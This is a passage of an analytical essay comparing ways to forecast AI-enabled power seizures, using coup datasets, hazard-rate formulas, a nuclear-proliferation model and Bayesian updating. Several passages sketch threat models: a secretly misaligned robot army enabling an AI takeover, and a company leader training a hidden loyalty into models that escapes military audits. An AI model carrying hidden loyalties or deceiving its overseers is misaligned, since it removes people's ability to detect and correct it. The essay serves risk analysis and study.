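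If AI obeys reliably and leaders know it, both an attempt and its success become more likely. But a leader may trust an AI that is secretly misaligned. Davidson describes a president who thinks a robot army is loyal to him, uses it to stage a coup, and so helps set up an AI takeover. In that world *a* is high, but the chance that a human ends up in lasting control is low. If the table paired each 0.7 with a 0.1, both factors would still average 0.4, but P would be only 7%.

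The two worlds in the table also affect the combined estimate for two routes. If each route has a 49% chance of success in the dangerous world and a 1% chance in the safe one, and the routes are independent within each world, the chance that at least one succeeds is 74% in the dangerous world and 2% in the safe one. The average is 38%. Treating the routes as fully independent, each with a 25% chance, would give 44%. In this example, shared conditions raise the estimate for a single route but reduce how much a second route adds.

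### Arguments over the method

The best reason to multiply judged steps is that people can then argue about each one, whereas a critic of the overall 10% from July could say only that it seemed too high. Someone who shares Davidson's view of executives but thinks the military would almost certainly discover a hidden loyalty could cut the second step to 10%, which gives 4% overall. The disagreement would then be about how well military testing works, which researchers can investigate now, for example by having one team hide a loyalty in a model and another try to find it.

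Breaking an estimate down can also reveal that its author's beliefs are inconsistent. Davidson started at 10%, but gave values for the steps that multiply to 16%. He then remembered the head of state as a second route and began to wonder whether his 10% was too low. To keep it, he would have to lower the value of one of the steps or account for the chance that the conditions he called likely don't hold. Arguing that the two routes overlap would not be enough, because even complete overlap leaves the total at 16%.

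An obvious objection is that no data determine either factor. The record of past coups does not support Davidson's 40% for success, although the figure is close to the roughly 45% of recorded attempts that have succeeded. He did not derive it from that record, which mostly covers soldiers who needed other people's help. Defenders can reply that an unprecedented event requires judgement under any method, and that a single overall figure only hides that judgement. This is a good reason to show the steps, but it does not show that the product is accurate.

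The estimate also depends on how many steps the forecaster divides the scenario into. Suppose he splits the success of a company coup into four: the loyalty escapes detection, it spreads to specialised weapons, the rest of the military stands aside, and the AI obeys. Even if he gives each step a 70% chance, which may sound generous, the chance of success is 24% rather than 40%, and Davidson's estimate falls from 16% to below 10%.

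Long chains like this tend to omit alternatives to a blocked step. For example, a plotter who could not build a secret loyalty into military systems might try to hack them instead, which 80,000 Hours treats as a separate way to stage a coup. Estimating the probability of each step given all the earlier ones helps with the multiplication but does not add the missing alternatives.

Listing more alternatives raises the estimate, so the forecaster also needs a rule for what to include. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, discussed with 80,000 Hours the worry that focusing on power grabs misses other ways power could become concentrated. For instance, a company might become so rich that governments depend on it, or people might rely on AI advisers that favour the company's interests. These may matter just as much, but some involve no illegitimate seizure of a state, and a forecaster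 who includes those is estimating the probability of a broader event.

Davidson's multiplication does not include the length of the period. He gave 10% both when Docker asked about 30 years and when Filan set no period. When Docker asked about five years, Davidson found the question tough and gave no number. He said he would see no risk on that timescale if it weren't possible that automating AI research could speed up AI progress enormously.

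Davidson has a reason to treat the whole period as one unit. He told Docker that he expects countries to go through a period of heightened danger. If they deploy AI systems that maintain a balance of power, they could end up much more resistant to coups than democracies are today. On this view, 10% could be the risk over the whole dangerous period, and 30 years could simply be long enough to include it. But a longer dangerous period may give more people a chance to attempt a seizure, or let the same person try again. A forecaster can allow for this by defining *a* as the chance of at least one attempt before a stated date, and *s* as the chance that at least one of those attempts succeeds. The forecaster must then decide how much to change both if the date moves.

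## How is a hazard estimate made?

To make a hazard estimate, a forecaster divides the number of past events by the time in which they could have happened, then applies that rate to the length of the window. For coups, the usual unit of time is the country-year, which is one country observed for one year.

### Counts and rates

Powell and Thyne found 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, and 227 of them succeeded. They began with 2,141 candidate events from 14 earlier lists and excluded about 800, most often because they could find no evidence of the event or because nobody had openly moved against the leader.

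Powell and Thyne still add to their list of coup attempts. The news site Noon Post gives a total of 492 attempts since the 1950s, and *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a study of how leaders lose office, counts 245 removals by coup from 1950 to 2024 in the same data. In late 2025, soldiers took power in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau and failed to in Benin, all within eight weeks, according to DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025). On 29 August 2026, soldiers in Niger's capital fought forces loyal to the ruling junta for several hours before the defence ministry claimed to be back in control, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026). Powell and Thyne entered the Niger attempt the same day and gave themselves a week to record the outcome. If the 492 runs to the end of 2024, these four events bring the totals to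 496 attempts and 247 successes. Both totals may soon change, because Powell and Thyne have announced substantial revisions.

The world had about 150 independent states on average between 1950 and 2010, so those 61 years contain roughly 9,000 country-years. Dividing 227 successes by 9,000 gives a rate of 2.5% a year. The formula P = 1 − exp(−hT) turns this into an 11.8% chance of a successful coup in a five-year window. The table repeats the calculation for other groups. (These are simple divisions of published counts by approximate numbers of countries, and none of the researchers named here published the results as forecasts.)

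| Group | Country-years | Successful coups | Rate per year | Chance in five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World, 1950–2010 | 9,000 | 227 | 2.5% | 11.8% |
| World, 2011 to September 2026 | 3,100 | 20 | 0.65% | 3.2% |
| Africa, 2020–2025 | 324 | 10 | 3.1% | 14.3% |
| Europe, 1950–2010 | 1,800 | 4 | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| 25 rich, long-standing democracies, 1950–2010 | 1,500 | 0 (assumed) | 0.03% | 0.2% |

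The count of ten African coups comes from a list in Modern Ghana's *Africa coups*. Africa's recent rate is nearly five times the world's, which is itself about a quarter of what it was before 2011. Some years in the mid-1960s had 12 successful coups, compared with about one a year in the decade before 2021.

Powell and Thyne's article breaks the counts down by region, not by wealth or type of government. Europe had 12 coup attempts in 61 years, and a third of them succeeded, but it included dictatorships and new democracies as well as rich, settled democracies. The last row of the table therefore assumes a group of 25 countries that went the whole period without a successful coup.

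Dividing zero coups by 1,500 country-years gives a rate of zero, but the record is too short to justify that estimate. If the true rate were 0.2% a year, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no coups in the record, so any rate below 0.2% is fairly consistent with it. One convention is to count half a coup instead of zero, which gives the 0.03% in the table. Even a rate of 0.2% a year means only a 1% chance of a coup over five years.

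The estimate for a five-year window therefore ranges from about 14% to under 0.2%, depending on which countries and years the forecaster thinks are comparable. The bottom of the table looks more relevant to the United States. Davidson's guesses for a 30-year window are 2% without AI and 10% with it. At a constant rate, these are 0.07% and 0.35% a year, and the figure without AI is similar to those at the bottom of the table.

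The definition of a coup also affects the rate. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 realised coups from 1945 to early 2026, nearly twice Powell and Thyne's number for a slightly shorter period. A forecaster who used the Cline Center's list would start from a much higher rate.

### How much a higher success rate can do

The hazard rate is the product of two things:

h = λ × s

Here λ (lambda) is the number of attempts per country per year, and s is the share that succeed. In Powell and Thyne's data up to 2010, λ is 5.1% and s is 49.7%, which gives the 2.5% in the table.

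AI could at most roughly double the rate of successful coups by making attempts more effective, because there cannot be more successful coups than attempts. If every attempt succeeded, the rate would rise from 2.5% to 5.1% a year, and the five-year chance of a successful coup would rise from about 12% to 22%.

The exact limit is 1/s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed, so it varies with the data. Twelve of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeded, and Index on Censorship reports Powell's count of eight successes in 13 African attempts from 2021 to 2023. If two-thirds of attempts already succeed, making every attempt succeed would raise the rate of successful attempts by only 50%. In Europe, where a third succeeded, it would triple the rate.

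The estimate also depends on whether plots count as attempts. The Cline Center lists 472 realised coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. If every attempt had succeeded, the rate would be 1.9 times as high excluding conspiracies, or 2.5 times as high including them. The reason to include them is that AI might have helped the plotters act before anyone caught them.

Any larger rise has to come from more attempts. Davidson's two guesses imply that AI makes a successful seizure in the United States about five times as frequent. If half of attempts would succeed without AI, AI can at most double the success rate, so attempts must become at least two and a half times as frequent. But an attempt in an established democracy might almost always fail today. If 19 out of 20 would fail, AI could raise the rate of successful seizures up to twentyfold without anyone becoming more willing to try.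 There have been too few attempts in such countries to measure *s* there.

Attempts could become more frequent because better odds of success tempt more people, or because AI gives new kinds of people the means to try. The record of past coups contains very little evidence about the second possibility. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2026) found in *Coup leaders* that soldiers led most coups between 1950 and 2020, and civilians led only a small number.

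New routes are easy to add to a hazard model if they are independent. The rates for a military coup, a seizure by the head of state and a seizure by a company leader can then be summed. For example, two routes with rates of 0.2% a year each give a combined rate of 0.4% a year, or about 2% over five years. The formula avoids the double counting that made Davidson's two probabilities awkward to add, but it doesn't account for dependence between the routes.

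### Countries that are not at risk

A single worldwide rate hides the difference in coup risk between countries such as Norway and Niger. Powell and Thyne recorded coup attempts in only 94 states, and coups are concentrated in some of those. allAfrica's *Mali*, an opinion piece based on 222 African coups and attempts since 1960, reports that about seven in ten countries with one successful coup later have a second.

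A split-population model allows for this by assuming that some countries are at risk and the rest are not. Medical statisticians use the same idea for diseases that some patients never get back after treatment. Let π be the share of countries at risk and h the rate among them. For a country picked at random, the chance of a coup within T years is

P = π × (1 − exp(−hT))

Suppose half of all countries have a rate of 5% a year and the other half have a rate of zero, so the average is 2.5%, as in the record. Over five years, this split model gives a P of 11.1%, close to the 11.8% from a uniform rate of 2.5%. Over 50 years, the split model gives 46%, while the uniform rate gives 71%. P can never exceed 50% in the split model, however long the window, because half of the countries are not at risk.

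In this model, a long period without a coup is also evidence that a country is at lower risk. In the same example, a country that has gone 30 years without a coup has an 18% chance of being in the group at risk, down from 50% at the start. Under a uniform rate, those 30 years would not change the forecast.

Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014) used such models in *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* to forecast which states would have an irregular leadership change. They worked for the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research programme. An irregular leadership change is any entry into or exit from power that breaks a state's rules or conventions. Besides coups, this includes successful rebellions and resignations under pressure from protests, such as Emil Boc's resignation as prime minister of Romania in 2012. Military coups made up 35% of the cases and mass protests another 38%.

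Beger and colleagues built seven models on different themes, including finance, leaders' characteristics and contagion from other countries. The data cover up to 168 countries month by month from March 2001 to March 2014, with 45 irregular changes. One part of each model uses slow-changing factors, such as a country's wealth and type of government, to estimate whether it is at risk. The other part uses fast-changing factors, such as protests or conflict inside the government, to estimate when a country at risk will have an irregular change. Beger and colleagues then averaged the seven forecasts, giving more weight to models that predicted well and added information the others lacked.

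The accuracy of a forecast of such rare events is hard to judge. With 45 events in about 26,000 country-months, someone who predicted "no change" every time would be right 99.8% of the time but would miss every change. So Beger and colleagues also looked at recall, the share of actual changes that the model flags, and precision, the share of flags followed by an actual change. They report that the combined forecast did better than any of the seven models alone.

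They delivered a real forecast on 8 May 2014, for April to September of that year. It gave some of the highest probabilities to Ukraine, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Yemen, Egypt and Thailand. Two weeks later the Thai army seized power. At the average rate in their data, five countries chosen at random would include at least one irregular change in six months only about 5% of the time, so this is some evidence that the method works. The evidence is weak, because Thailand had been through months of protests and a newspaper reader might have named it too.

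For AI-enabled power seizure, the useful part of the method is that it separates whether a country is at risk from when an event happens. A United Nations Development Programme policy paper on the events in Madagascar, Guinea-Bissau and Benin makes a similar division without the statistics, separating structural root causes from developments closer to the crisis and from immediate triggers (UNDP, 2026). A split-population model fitted to past coups would put most rich democracies in the safe group. But a country can be in that group because plotters could not have found enough people to help them. AI could then move it into the at-risk group without any change in its wealth or constitution, and no variable in the 2014 models would capture this change.

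Countries change groups even without AI. Dahomey, now Benin, had nine coup attempts in its first 15 years of independence. It then had none from January 1975 until December 2025, according to Modern Ghana's *Benin’s failed coup*, whose author maintains another dataset of coups.

### A rate that responds to opportunity

Nuclear proliferation is a worked example of a hazard rate that AI raises. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) model the probability that some state develops nuclear weapons undetected over the next ten years. Their model has the same structure as h = λ × s, where λ is the rate at which states start secret programmes and s is the chance that a programme escapes detection.

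Both parts depend on how technologies for hiding a programme compare with technologies for finding one. Allison and Herzog give each side a score. The hiding score starts at 20 and rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120 as AI replaces scarce expertise. The detection score starts at 50 and jumps by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7, because governments tend to improve their monitoring after a crisis. The hiding score minus the detection score, G, starts at −30, so detection is well ahead at first.

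The chance of detecting a programme is

d = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + exp(0.4 × G))

This falls steeply when the two sides are close. It is 98% at a gap of −10 and 12% at a gap of +10, and it never drops below 10%. The rate of attempts per year is

λ = 0.05 × [1 + 3 / (1 + exp(−(G − 40)/10))]

While detection is ahead, the second term in the brackets is close to zero and the rate stays at about 5% a year for the whole world. When hiding is 40 points ahead, the rate is 12.5%, and it approaches 20% as the gap grows. (Under the formula, the rate doubles at a gap of about 33 points, although Allison and Herzog write that it doubles at about 45.) The increase represents two or three more states starting a secret programme once they think it would go undetected.

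To get the ten-year result, Allison and Herzog multiply λ by 1 − d at each moment and add up the products over the decade. The sum, R, is the expected number of undetected programmes, and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−R). They run the model for three speeds of technological progress. In the last column of the table, governments also invest early in detection, with jumps of 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6.

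| Progress in hiding technology | Rate fixed at 5% | Rate rises with opportunity | Rate rises, but detection improves early |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limited (doubles every 36 months) | 16% | 16% | Under 1% |
| Disruptive (every 25 months) | 23% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative (every 7 months) | 33% | 76% | 59% |

The middle columns show the same limit as the coup data. With the rate fixed at 5%, even a technology that hid programmes as well as the model allows from the first day would give R = 0.05 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.45, or a probability of 36%. The transformative case comes close to that limit, at 33%. The jump to 76% comes entirely from more states trying. Slow progress doesn't change the number of attempts, because hiding never gets far enough ahead to tempt anyone.

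None of these rates comes from an observed effect of AI. The 5% is an assumption, which Allison and Herzog defend partly by noting that about ten advanced states know how to make nuclear fuel but have no weapons, and that a 0.5% annual chance for each adds up to 5%. They also count four secret programmes that came to light between 1991 and 2024, which suggests about 11% a year, or 6% without the two that began before 1991. This count leaves out programmes that were never found, which are what the model is meant to predict. The fourfold increase has even less support. Allison and Herzog say their settings for it rest on "plausibility rather than precedent", and that the model is a way to organise thinking, not a forecast. Raising the maximum rate from two to six times the base rate more than doubles the expected number of undetected programmes.

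The same structure applies to power seizure. Suppose that in an established democracy the rate of attempts is 0.1% a year and half would succeed, which gives a 0.25% chance of a successful seizure in five years. If AI made every attempt succeed, the chance would be 0.5%. If it also made attempts four times as frequent, the chance would be 2%. These numbers are invented, but whatever the starting rate, doubling the success rate and quadrupling the number of attempts makes successful seizures eight times as frequent. Attempts could also become more frequent earlier than in the proliferation model, in which states wait for a large and obvious advantage. A chief executive with exclusive access to the best AI might see his advantage long before outsiders did.

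### Can past coups inform a forecast about AI?

Hazard estimates are attractive mainly because they start from data people can check. Anyone can dispute the number of country-years or the choice of comparison group and see how much the estimate changes. The estimate can also be updated as new events occur. Someone who adopted the 2.5% rate in 2010 could have lowered it as the yearly number of coups fell, whereas it's hard to say what Davidson would have to observe to lower his 40% to 30%.

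The method can also estimate the risk over any length of time. At a constant rate, Davidson's 10% over 30 years becomes 1.7% over five, a period for which he gave no number. He would probably reject that figure, because he thinks such an early risk depends on the automation of AI research. If so, the rate starts near zero and climbs. The general formula can represent this, but he would have to specify when the rate climbs and how high.

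One objection to estimating the hazard from past coups is that they needed many people to cooperate, and AI may remove that need. The coup attempt in Benin in December 2025 depended on whether people outside the plot stood aside. About a dozen plotters captured the national television station, occupied a military camp and took the two most senior army officers hostage. Then Nigeria sent fighter jets, and the regional bloc ECOWAS sent troops. According to Modern Ghana, any soldiers who were still undecided concluded that the government would win, and the coup collapsed. If AI systems did the soldiers' work, there might be no undecided soldiers to win over, and past coup rates would reflect a constraint that no longer exists.

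The same goes for sitting leaders. *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* explains presidential power grabs through the motives of the generals who back them, but a president with an obedient robot army would not need to motivate generals or anyone else.

A defender of the method can reply that the historical record is only a starting point, and that splitting the rate into attempts and successes shows where to correct it. AI that replaces soldiers raises *s*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, but this can multiply the rate by at most 1/*s*. Any further increase would have to come from more attempts. Some of the obstacles that stopped past coups may also remain. Nigeria's jets did not depend on the loyalty of anyone in Benin's army, and a plotter with a robot army might still face foreign governments that have robot armies too.

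This reply works better for countries that already have coups than for those that don't. If the starting rate is 0.03% a year and the forecaster ends up at 1%, he has multiplied it by about 30. Nearly all of his answer comes from that factor, so he could have written down 1% directly. He can still use the record to see how large a change he is predicting, which should make him ask where the extra attempts will come from, but he can't use it to judge whether 30 is more reasonable than 3.

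There is no starting rate for company leaders. They are absent from the data because Powell and Thyne's definition excludes them and because no company has yet had the necessary technology, so a count of zero gives no information about the risk they pose. A forecaster who wants to include seizures by company leaders has to choose a rate, which rests on judgement as much as Davidson's two figures of 40% do.

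## When do the two models agree, and when do they diverge?

Both models are special cases of a single model in which the window contains N opportunities. An opportunity is any moment when a seizure is feasible, such as a constitutional crisis in which most of the army would stand aside, or the arrival of an AI system that can hide a secret loyalty. An actor is disposed to try with probability q, and an attempt succeeds with probability s. While he is disposed to try, he takes every opportunity.

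(None of the researchers named here published this combined model. It is illustrative arithmetic, as are the worked figures below, and the values q = 10% and s = 50% are invented.)

With one opportunity, P = q × s = 5%, which is the one-shot formula with q in place of *a*. With more than one opportunity, P also depends on whether the actor's disposition lasts and whether a plotter who fails can try again.

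### Fixed and redrawn disposition

Disposition may be a fixed trait, so that a chief executive either would or would not seize a country and nothing later changes this. If he can keep trying after each failure,

P = q[1 − (1 − s)^N]

The term (1 − s)^N is the chance that N tries all fail. For ten tries at even odds, it is about one in a thousand. An actor disposed to try is therefore almost certain to succeed eventually, and P is close to q, the 10% chance that an actor is disposed to try. More opportunities cannot raise P above q, because nine actors in ten would never try.

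Disposition may instead be independent from one opportunity to the next, as if chance drew it afresh each time. This would be the case if each opportunity fell to a different person, or if one person's willingness depended on passing circumstances such as a looming election defeat or a criminal charge. Every opportunity then carries the same 5% risk, and the country has to get through all of them:

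P = 1 − (1 − qs)^N

If each opportunity independently carries a 5% chance of a successful seizure, the chance of at least one success in ten opportunities is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. This is a hazard model with discrete steps. If one opportunity arises each year, the hazard rate is about 5% a year, and the continuous formula from earlier gives 39% over ten years.

Failure may also put an end to the plotter. An actor with a fixed disposition then gets only one try, which he makes at the first opportunity, so P stays at 5% however many opportunities follow. For an actor whose willingness comes and goes, later opportunities still matter, because he may become willing at any of them. But he too has only one try, so P cannot exceed s:

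P = s[1 − (1 − q)^N]

| Opportunities | Fixed disposition, failure removes the plotter | Fixed disposition, plotter can retry | Redrawn disposition, failure removes the plotter | Redrawn disposition, plotter can retry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 7.5% | 9.5% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 5% | 9.7% | 20% | 23% |
| 10 | 5% | 10% | 33% | 40% |
| 20 | 5% | 10% | 44% | 64% |
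| No limit | 5% | 10% | 50% | 100% |

For ten opportunities, the highest answer is eight times the lowest, even though q and s are the same throughout. Davidson's two figures of 40% give 16% for one opportunity, but anywhere from 16% to 83% for ten, depending on the column.

The one-shot formula can still cover several attempts if the forecaster raises *a*, *s* or both as the number of opportunities grows. Under a fixed disposition with retries, going from one opportunity to ten leaves *a* at 10% but raises *s* from 50% to 99.9%, so the forecaster has to rethink how often persistent plotters win. Under a redrawn disposition with retries, *a* rises from 10% to 65% and *s* from 50% to 62%, so the forecaster mainly has to rethink how many people will try.

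Most real cases lie between the fixed and redrawn versions, because each leader's disposition persists but leaders are eventually replaced. Suppose there are ten opportunities, each leader's disposition is fixed, and leaders can retry. If one leader has all ten opportunities, P is 10%. If two leaders have five each, it is 18%, and if five leaders have two each, it is 32%. The head-of-state route in a democracy with term limits is therefore closer to the redrawn version, since elections regularly bring in new leaders. A company run by its founder for decades is closer to the fixed version. Several companies side by side have the same effect as several leaders in a row if their leaders' dispositions are independent and no company restrains the others.

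Success can also be fixed. An *s* of 50% could mean that each try has an independent 50% chance of success, or that the defences would stop every try in half of all possible worlds and none in the other half. In the second case a retry is pointless, because whatever stopped the plotter once will stop him again. If his disposition is fixed, P then stays at 5% however many times he can try. If it is redrawn at each opportunity, P is 33% for ten opportunities, the same as when failure removes the plotter. With AI, success probably depends on both chance and fixed obstacles. Whether a hidden loyalty gets past an audit may depend on luck, but if no training method can produce a loyalty that survives the audit, a second try will fail too.

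### What failure does to a plotter

Past coups give some idea of how often plotters get another chance. *How Jair Bolsonaro plotted to steal Brazil’s 2022 election* (De Bruin and Sullivan, 2025) cites an estimate that governments imprisoned or executed slightly over 60% of the conspirators in failed coups between 1950 and 2010. In Worldcrunch's *Marcos, Chávez — Now Bolsonaro*, the political scientists John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright, who have compiled a dataset of coup attempts since the Second World War, report that most leaders of failed coups survive and that about 40% of conspirators get off fairly lightly, often with a demotion, a dismissal or exile.

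If 40% of failed plotters can try again each time, the chance that a disposed actor eventually succeeds is

s / [1 − 0.4 × (1 − s)]

when there is no limit on opportunities. For s = 50% this is 62.5%, so P is 6.3%, much closer to the 5% for permanent removal than to the 10% for free retries. The estimate is rough in both directions. A demoted officer may have no troops left, while a prisoner may get out.

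Some coup plotters do come back after failing. Jerry Rawlings led a failed coup in Ghana in May 1979, seized power in another the next month, and seized it again in 1981. Hugo Chávez went to jail for a failed coup in 1992 and won Venezuela's presidential election in 1998. His return would not count as a second attempt here, because he won by legitimate means, but it shows that a plotter can still gain power after prison.

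Soldiers who fail to seize power are less likely than politicians to get another chance. De Bruin and Sullivan explain that an officer who loses his post also loses the weapons and troops he would need to try again. A civilian plotter relies on rallying the public, and his supporters usually stay with him after he leaves office. Few constitutions explicitly bar failed plotters from standing for election, and such bans can be hard to enforce. Brazil went further than most countries when its electoral court barred Jair Bolsonaro from office until 2030 and its Supreme Court sentenced him in September 2025 to more than 27 years in prison.

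A sitting leader whose self-coup fails may keep his post, though this is rare. In democracies, such leaders are most often impeached and removed, as South Korea's Yoon Suk Yeol was in April 2025. Chin and Wright's dataset has one exception, Nayib Bukele of El Salvador. In February 2020 he brought armed soldiers into the legislature and threatened to dissolve it, then backed down. He faced no legal penalty, his party won a supermajority the following year, and he won re-election in 2024.

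The head of an AI company has some of both kinds of resource. If his board dismissed him, he would lose access to the company's models, much as a dismissed officer loses his troops. But he would lose nothing from a failure that nobody noticed. If he tried to train a secret loyalty into a model and failed, he could try again with the next model, and there would be no record of the first attempt. We cannot tell from the coup figures how common such unnoticed failures would be, because the figures only cover conspirators who were caught.

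Retries matter most when a single try is unlikely to work. If s is 10% instead of 50%, P is 1% when a disposed actor gets one try and 6.5% when it gets ten free tries. An established democracy, where nearly any attempt might fail today, therefore gains a great deal from preventing anyone who fails from trying again.

Removing one plotter does not make a country safe if there are others. ADF Magazine's *Why Are Military Coups Returning to Africa* (2023) counts 11 failed, thwarted or completed coups in Sudan between 1958 and 1971. Four of these came in 1969, and only one of the four was completed. If each new plotter has an independent 10% chance of being disposed to try, the redrawn formula applies to the country even though each individual gets only one attempt.

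Sudan's history fits what researchers call the coup trap, the link between past coups and later attempts that Powell also found. *The Coup Trap*, a short review of the research, describes it as a pattern across many countries. *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup*, an LSE student project using data on 150 countries from 1980 to 2024, found that a coup in the previous five years was associated with a predicted risk about 10 percentage points higher.

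One possible explanation is that some countries are persistently prone to coups. Londregan and Poole (1990), in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, found that a country's economic well-being significantly affects the probability that a coup will overthrow its government, and poverty tends to last. In that case, an attempt reveals a danger that was already there, just as a failed attempt reveals a disposed actor in the fixed version of the model. Another possible explanation is that each coup makes the next more likely. The LSE students suggest that past coups damage the legitimacy of civilian rule and show future plotters that a coup can succeed.

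If the second explanation applies to AI, even a failed seizure would raise q for everyone who hears of it. The failure could also lower s by alerting the defenders. The combined model leaves out both effects, and the coup record provides little evidence about which would be larger.

### The length of the window

The combined model counts opportunities, but most forecasts are about years. Take the 16% from multiplying Davidson's two steps, and assume that the forecaster had a five-year window in mind. The constant rate that gives the same answer is

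h = −ln(1 − 0.16) / 5 = 3.5% a year

where ln is the natural logarithm, the reverse of exp. The two models now agree exactly about a five-year window. If the window turns out to last ten years, the hazard model gives 29% and the one-shot model still gives 16%. If it lasts two and a half, the hazard model gives 8%. The 29% is the same figure that came from combining two independent routes of 16% each, and for the same reason. Under a constant rate, a second five years is one more independent chance for a seizure to happen.

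The equivalent rate depends heavily on the length the forecaster had in mind:

| Window behind the 16% | Equivalent annual rate | Chance over ten years at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | 3.5% | 29% |
| 10 years | 1.7% | 16% |
| 20 years | 0.9% | 8% |
| 30 years | 0.6% | 6% |

Two people who both say "16%" may therefore disagree by a factor of six about the danger in a given year. People who give different totals may also agree about the yearly danger. It helps to ask how long a window each estimate covers before arguing about the probability.

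The one-shot model can also be written as a hazard model. *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, treats a transition risk as an impulse of hazard, a spike so brief that all the risk falls at one moment. On a graph of survival probability over time, a constant hazard rate gives a smooth exponential decline, and a spike gives a single vertical drop. The date of the drop doesn't affect the chance of surviving to a given later time, unless the size of the drop or the hazard afterwards depends on that date. If nobody knows the date, the drop becomes a gentler slope of the same total height.

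The two models are hard to tell apart when the timing of a one-shot decision is unknown. Suppose the decision carries a 16% risk of a seizure and is equally likely to come in any of the next ten years. Seen from today, the risk is 1.6% in each year, which looks like a hazard rate. The models diverge only after the decision, when the one-shot risk is gone but a hazard would have continued. An observer who cannot tell whether a chief executive has already considered and rejected a seizure doesn't know whether the one-shot risk has passed.

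A forecast can contain a spike and a steady rate together, in which case

P = 1 − (1 − p) × exp(−hT)

where p is the size of the spike. If each contributes half of the accumulated hazard behind the 16% for five years, p is 8.3% and h is 1.7% a year. Over ten years P is then 23%, about halfway between the 16% and the 29%. So a forecaster does not have to choose one model outright, but he does have to say how much of the danger comes from passing through a critical moment and how much from each further year of exposure.

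### An uncertain rate

So far the hazard rate has been a known number. If the forecaster is unsure of it, putting the average guess into the formula gives too high an answer. For example, if the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 19% a year, the average is 10%. Over ten years, a rate of 1% gives a P of 9.5% and a rate of 19% gives 85%, for an average of 47%. Putting 10% into the formula instead gives 63%.

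This happens because a seizure can only come first once. Moving from 10% to 19% a year adds just 22 percentage points over the decade, since a seizure was already likely, while moving from 10% to 1% takes away 54. The gap between the two answers grows with the length of the window:

| Window | Rate certainly 10% | Rate 1% or 19%, equal odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 5 years | 39% | 33% |
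| 10 years | 63% | 47% |
| 20 years | 86% | 58% |

Biologists and psychologists have used the same mathematics to study delayed rewards. An animal that stores food may lose it to a thief, so food it can only eat later is worth less to it now. If the hazard of theft is constant and known, the value of the store should fall exponentially with the delay. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, noted that people in experiments discount future rewards as if the hazard fell with delay. Uncertainty about the hazard produces this pattern. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* explains that the decision-maker should weight the exponential curve for each possible rate by the probability that the rate is the true one, and that the weighted average is approximately a hyperbola.

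For one particular spread of rates the curve is exactly hyperbolic. If the possible rates themselves follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low rates are the most likely and very high ones are possible but rare, the survival probability is 1/(1 + kT). The chance of a seizure is then

P = kT / (1 + kT)

With k at 10% a year, this formula gives a probability of 50% over ten years and 67% over twenty. It is convenient for someone who has an estimate of the average rate but is very unsure of it.

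The reduction only occurs if the uncertainty lasts. If the rate is known to be 1% for five years and 19% for the next five, the total is the same as for a steady 10%, and P is still 63%. If the rate were picked at random from 1% and 19% each year, P would be 62%. It drops to 47% only when one of the two rates holds for the whole decade and the forecaster doesn't know which. Fixed and redrawn dispositions differ in the same way. The fixed version is an extreme case of an uncertain rate, with a 10% chance that the actor is dangerous and a 90% chance that his rate is zero. The split-population model in the previous section has the same form.

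Uncertainty about the rate lowers the total risk compared with using the average rate, but it can raise the total compared with using a forecaster's best guess. For example, a forecaster might think the rate is most likely 1% a year but allow a one in ten chance that it is 20%. The best guess alone gives a 9.5% risk over ten years. Including the 20% case raises this to 17%, because the average rate is 2.9%, nearly three times the best guess. Many people who worry about AI-enabled power seizure probably hold similar beliefs, with most of the risk coming from a scenario they consider unlikely.

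### What quiet years teach

As in the split-population model, years without a seizure are evidence that an uncertain rate is low. If the rate is initially thought equally likely to be 19% or 1%, then after ten years without a seizure the probability that it is 19% falls from 50% to 14%, and the expected rate falls from 10% to 3.6%, although the true rate has not changed.

Statisticians have long known that this can mislead people. According to *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007), reliability data often seem to show machines failing less as they age, even though machines wear out. Frank Proschan examined the times between failures in a fleet of aircraft. A constant failure rate fitted each plane's data, but the rate could differ from plane to plane. When he pooled the planes, he found a falling rate, because planes with high rates produce many short intervals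 between failures and the longest intervals come mostly from the reliable planes.

In mortality statistics, deaths produce the effect. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) models the fall in mortality after birth by assuming that each person has some number of hidden clocks, any of which can go off and kill them. Every clock has the same constant rate of going off. People with many clocks tend to die early, so the survivors have fewer on average, and the population's death rate falls even though the rate of each clock stays the same.

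To apply this to a single actor, imagine that there is a 10% chance he is disposed to seize power, and that if he is, he would make an attempt at a rate of 0.3 a year once he could. The chance that a disposed actor would stay quiet for t years is exp(−0.3t), which is 41% for three years. An actor who is not disposed always stays quiet. By Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, the chance that he is disposed after three quiet years is

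(0.1 × 0.41) / (0.1 × 0.41 + 0.9) = 4.3%

The table shows this for other periods. The last column is for an actor who does not yet have the ability, so he would attempt a seizure at a rate of only 0.005 a year even if he were disposed to.

| Quiet years | Chance he is disposed, if he has the ability | Chance he is disposed, if he lacks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 7.6% | 10% |
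| 3 | 4.3% | 9.9% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 9.8% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 9.6% |

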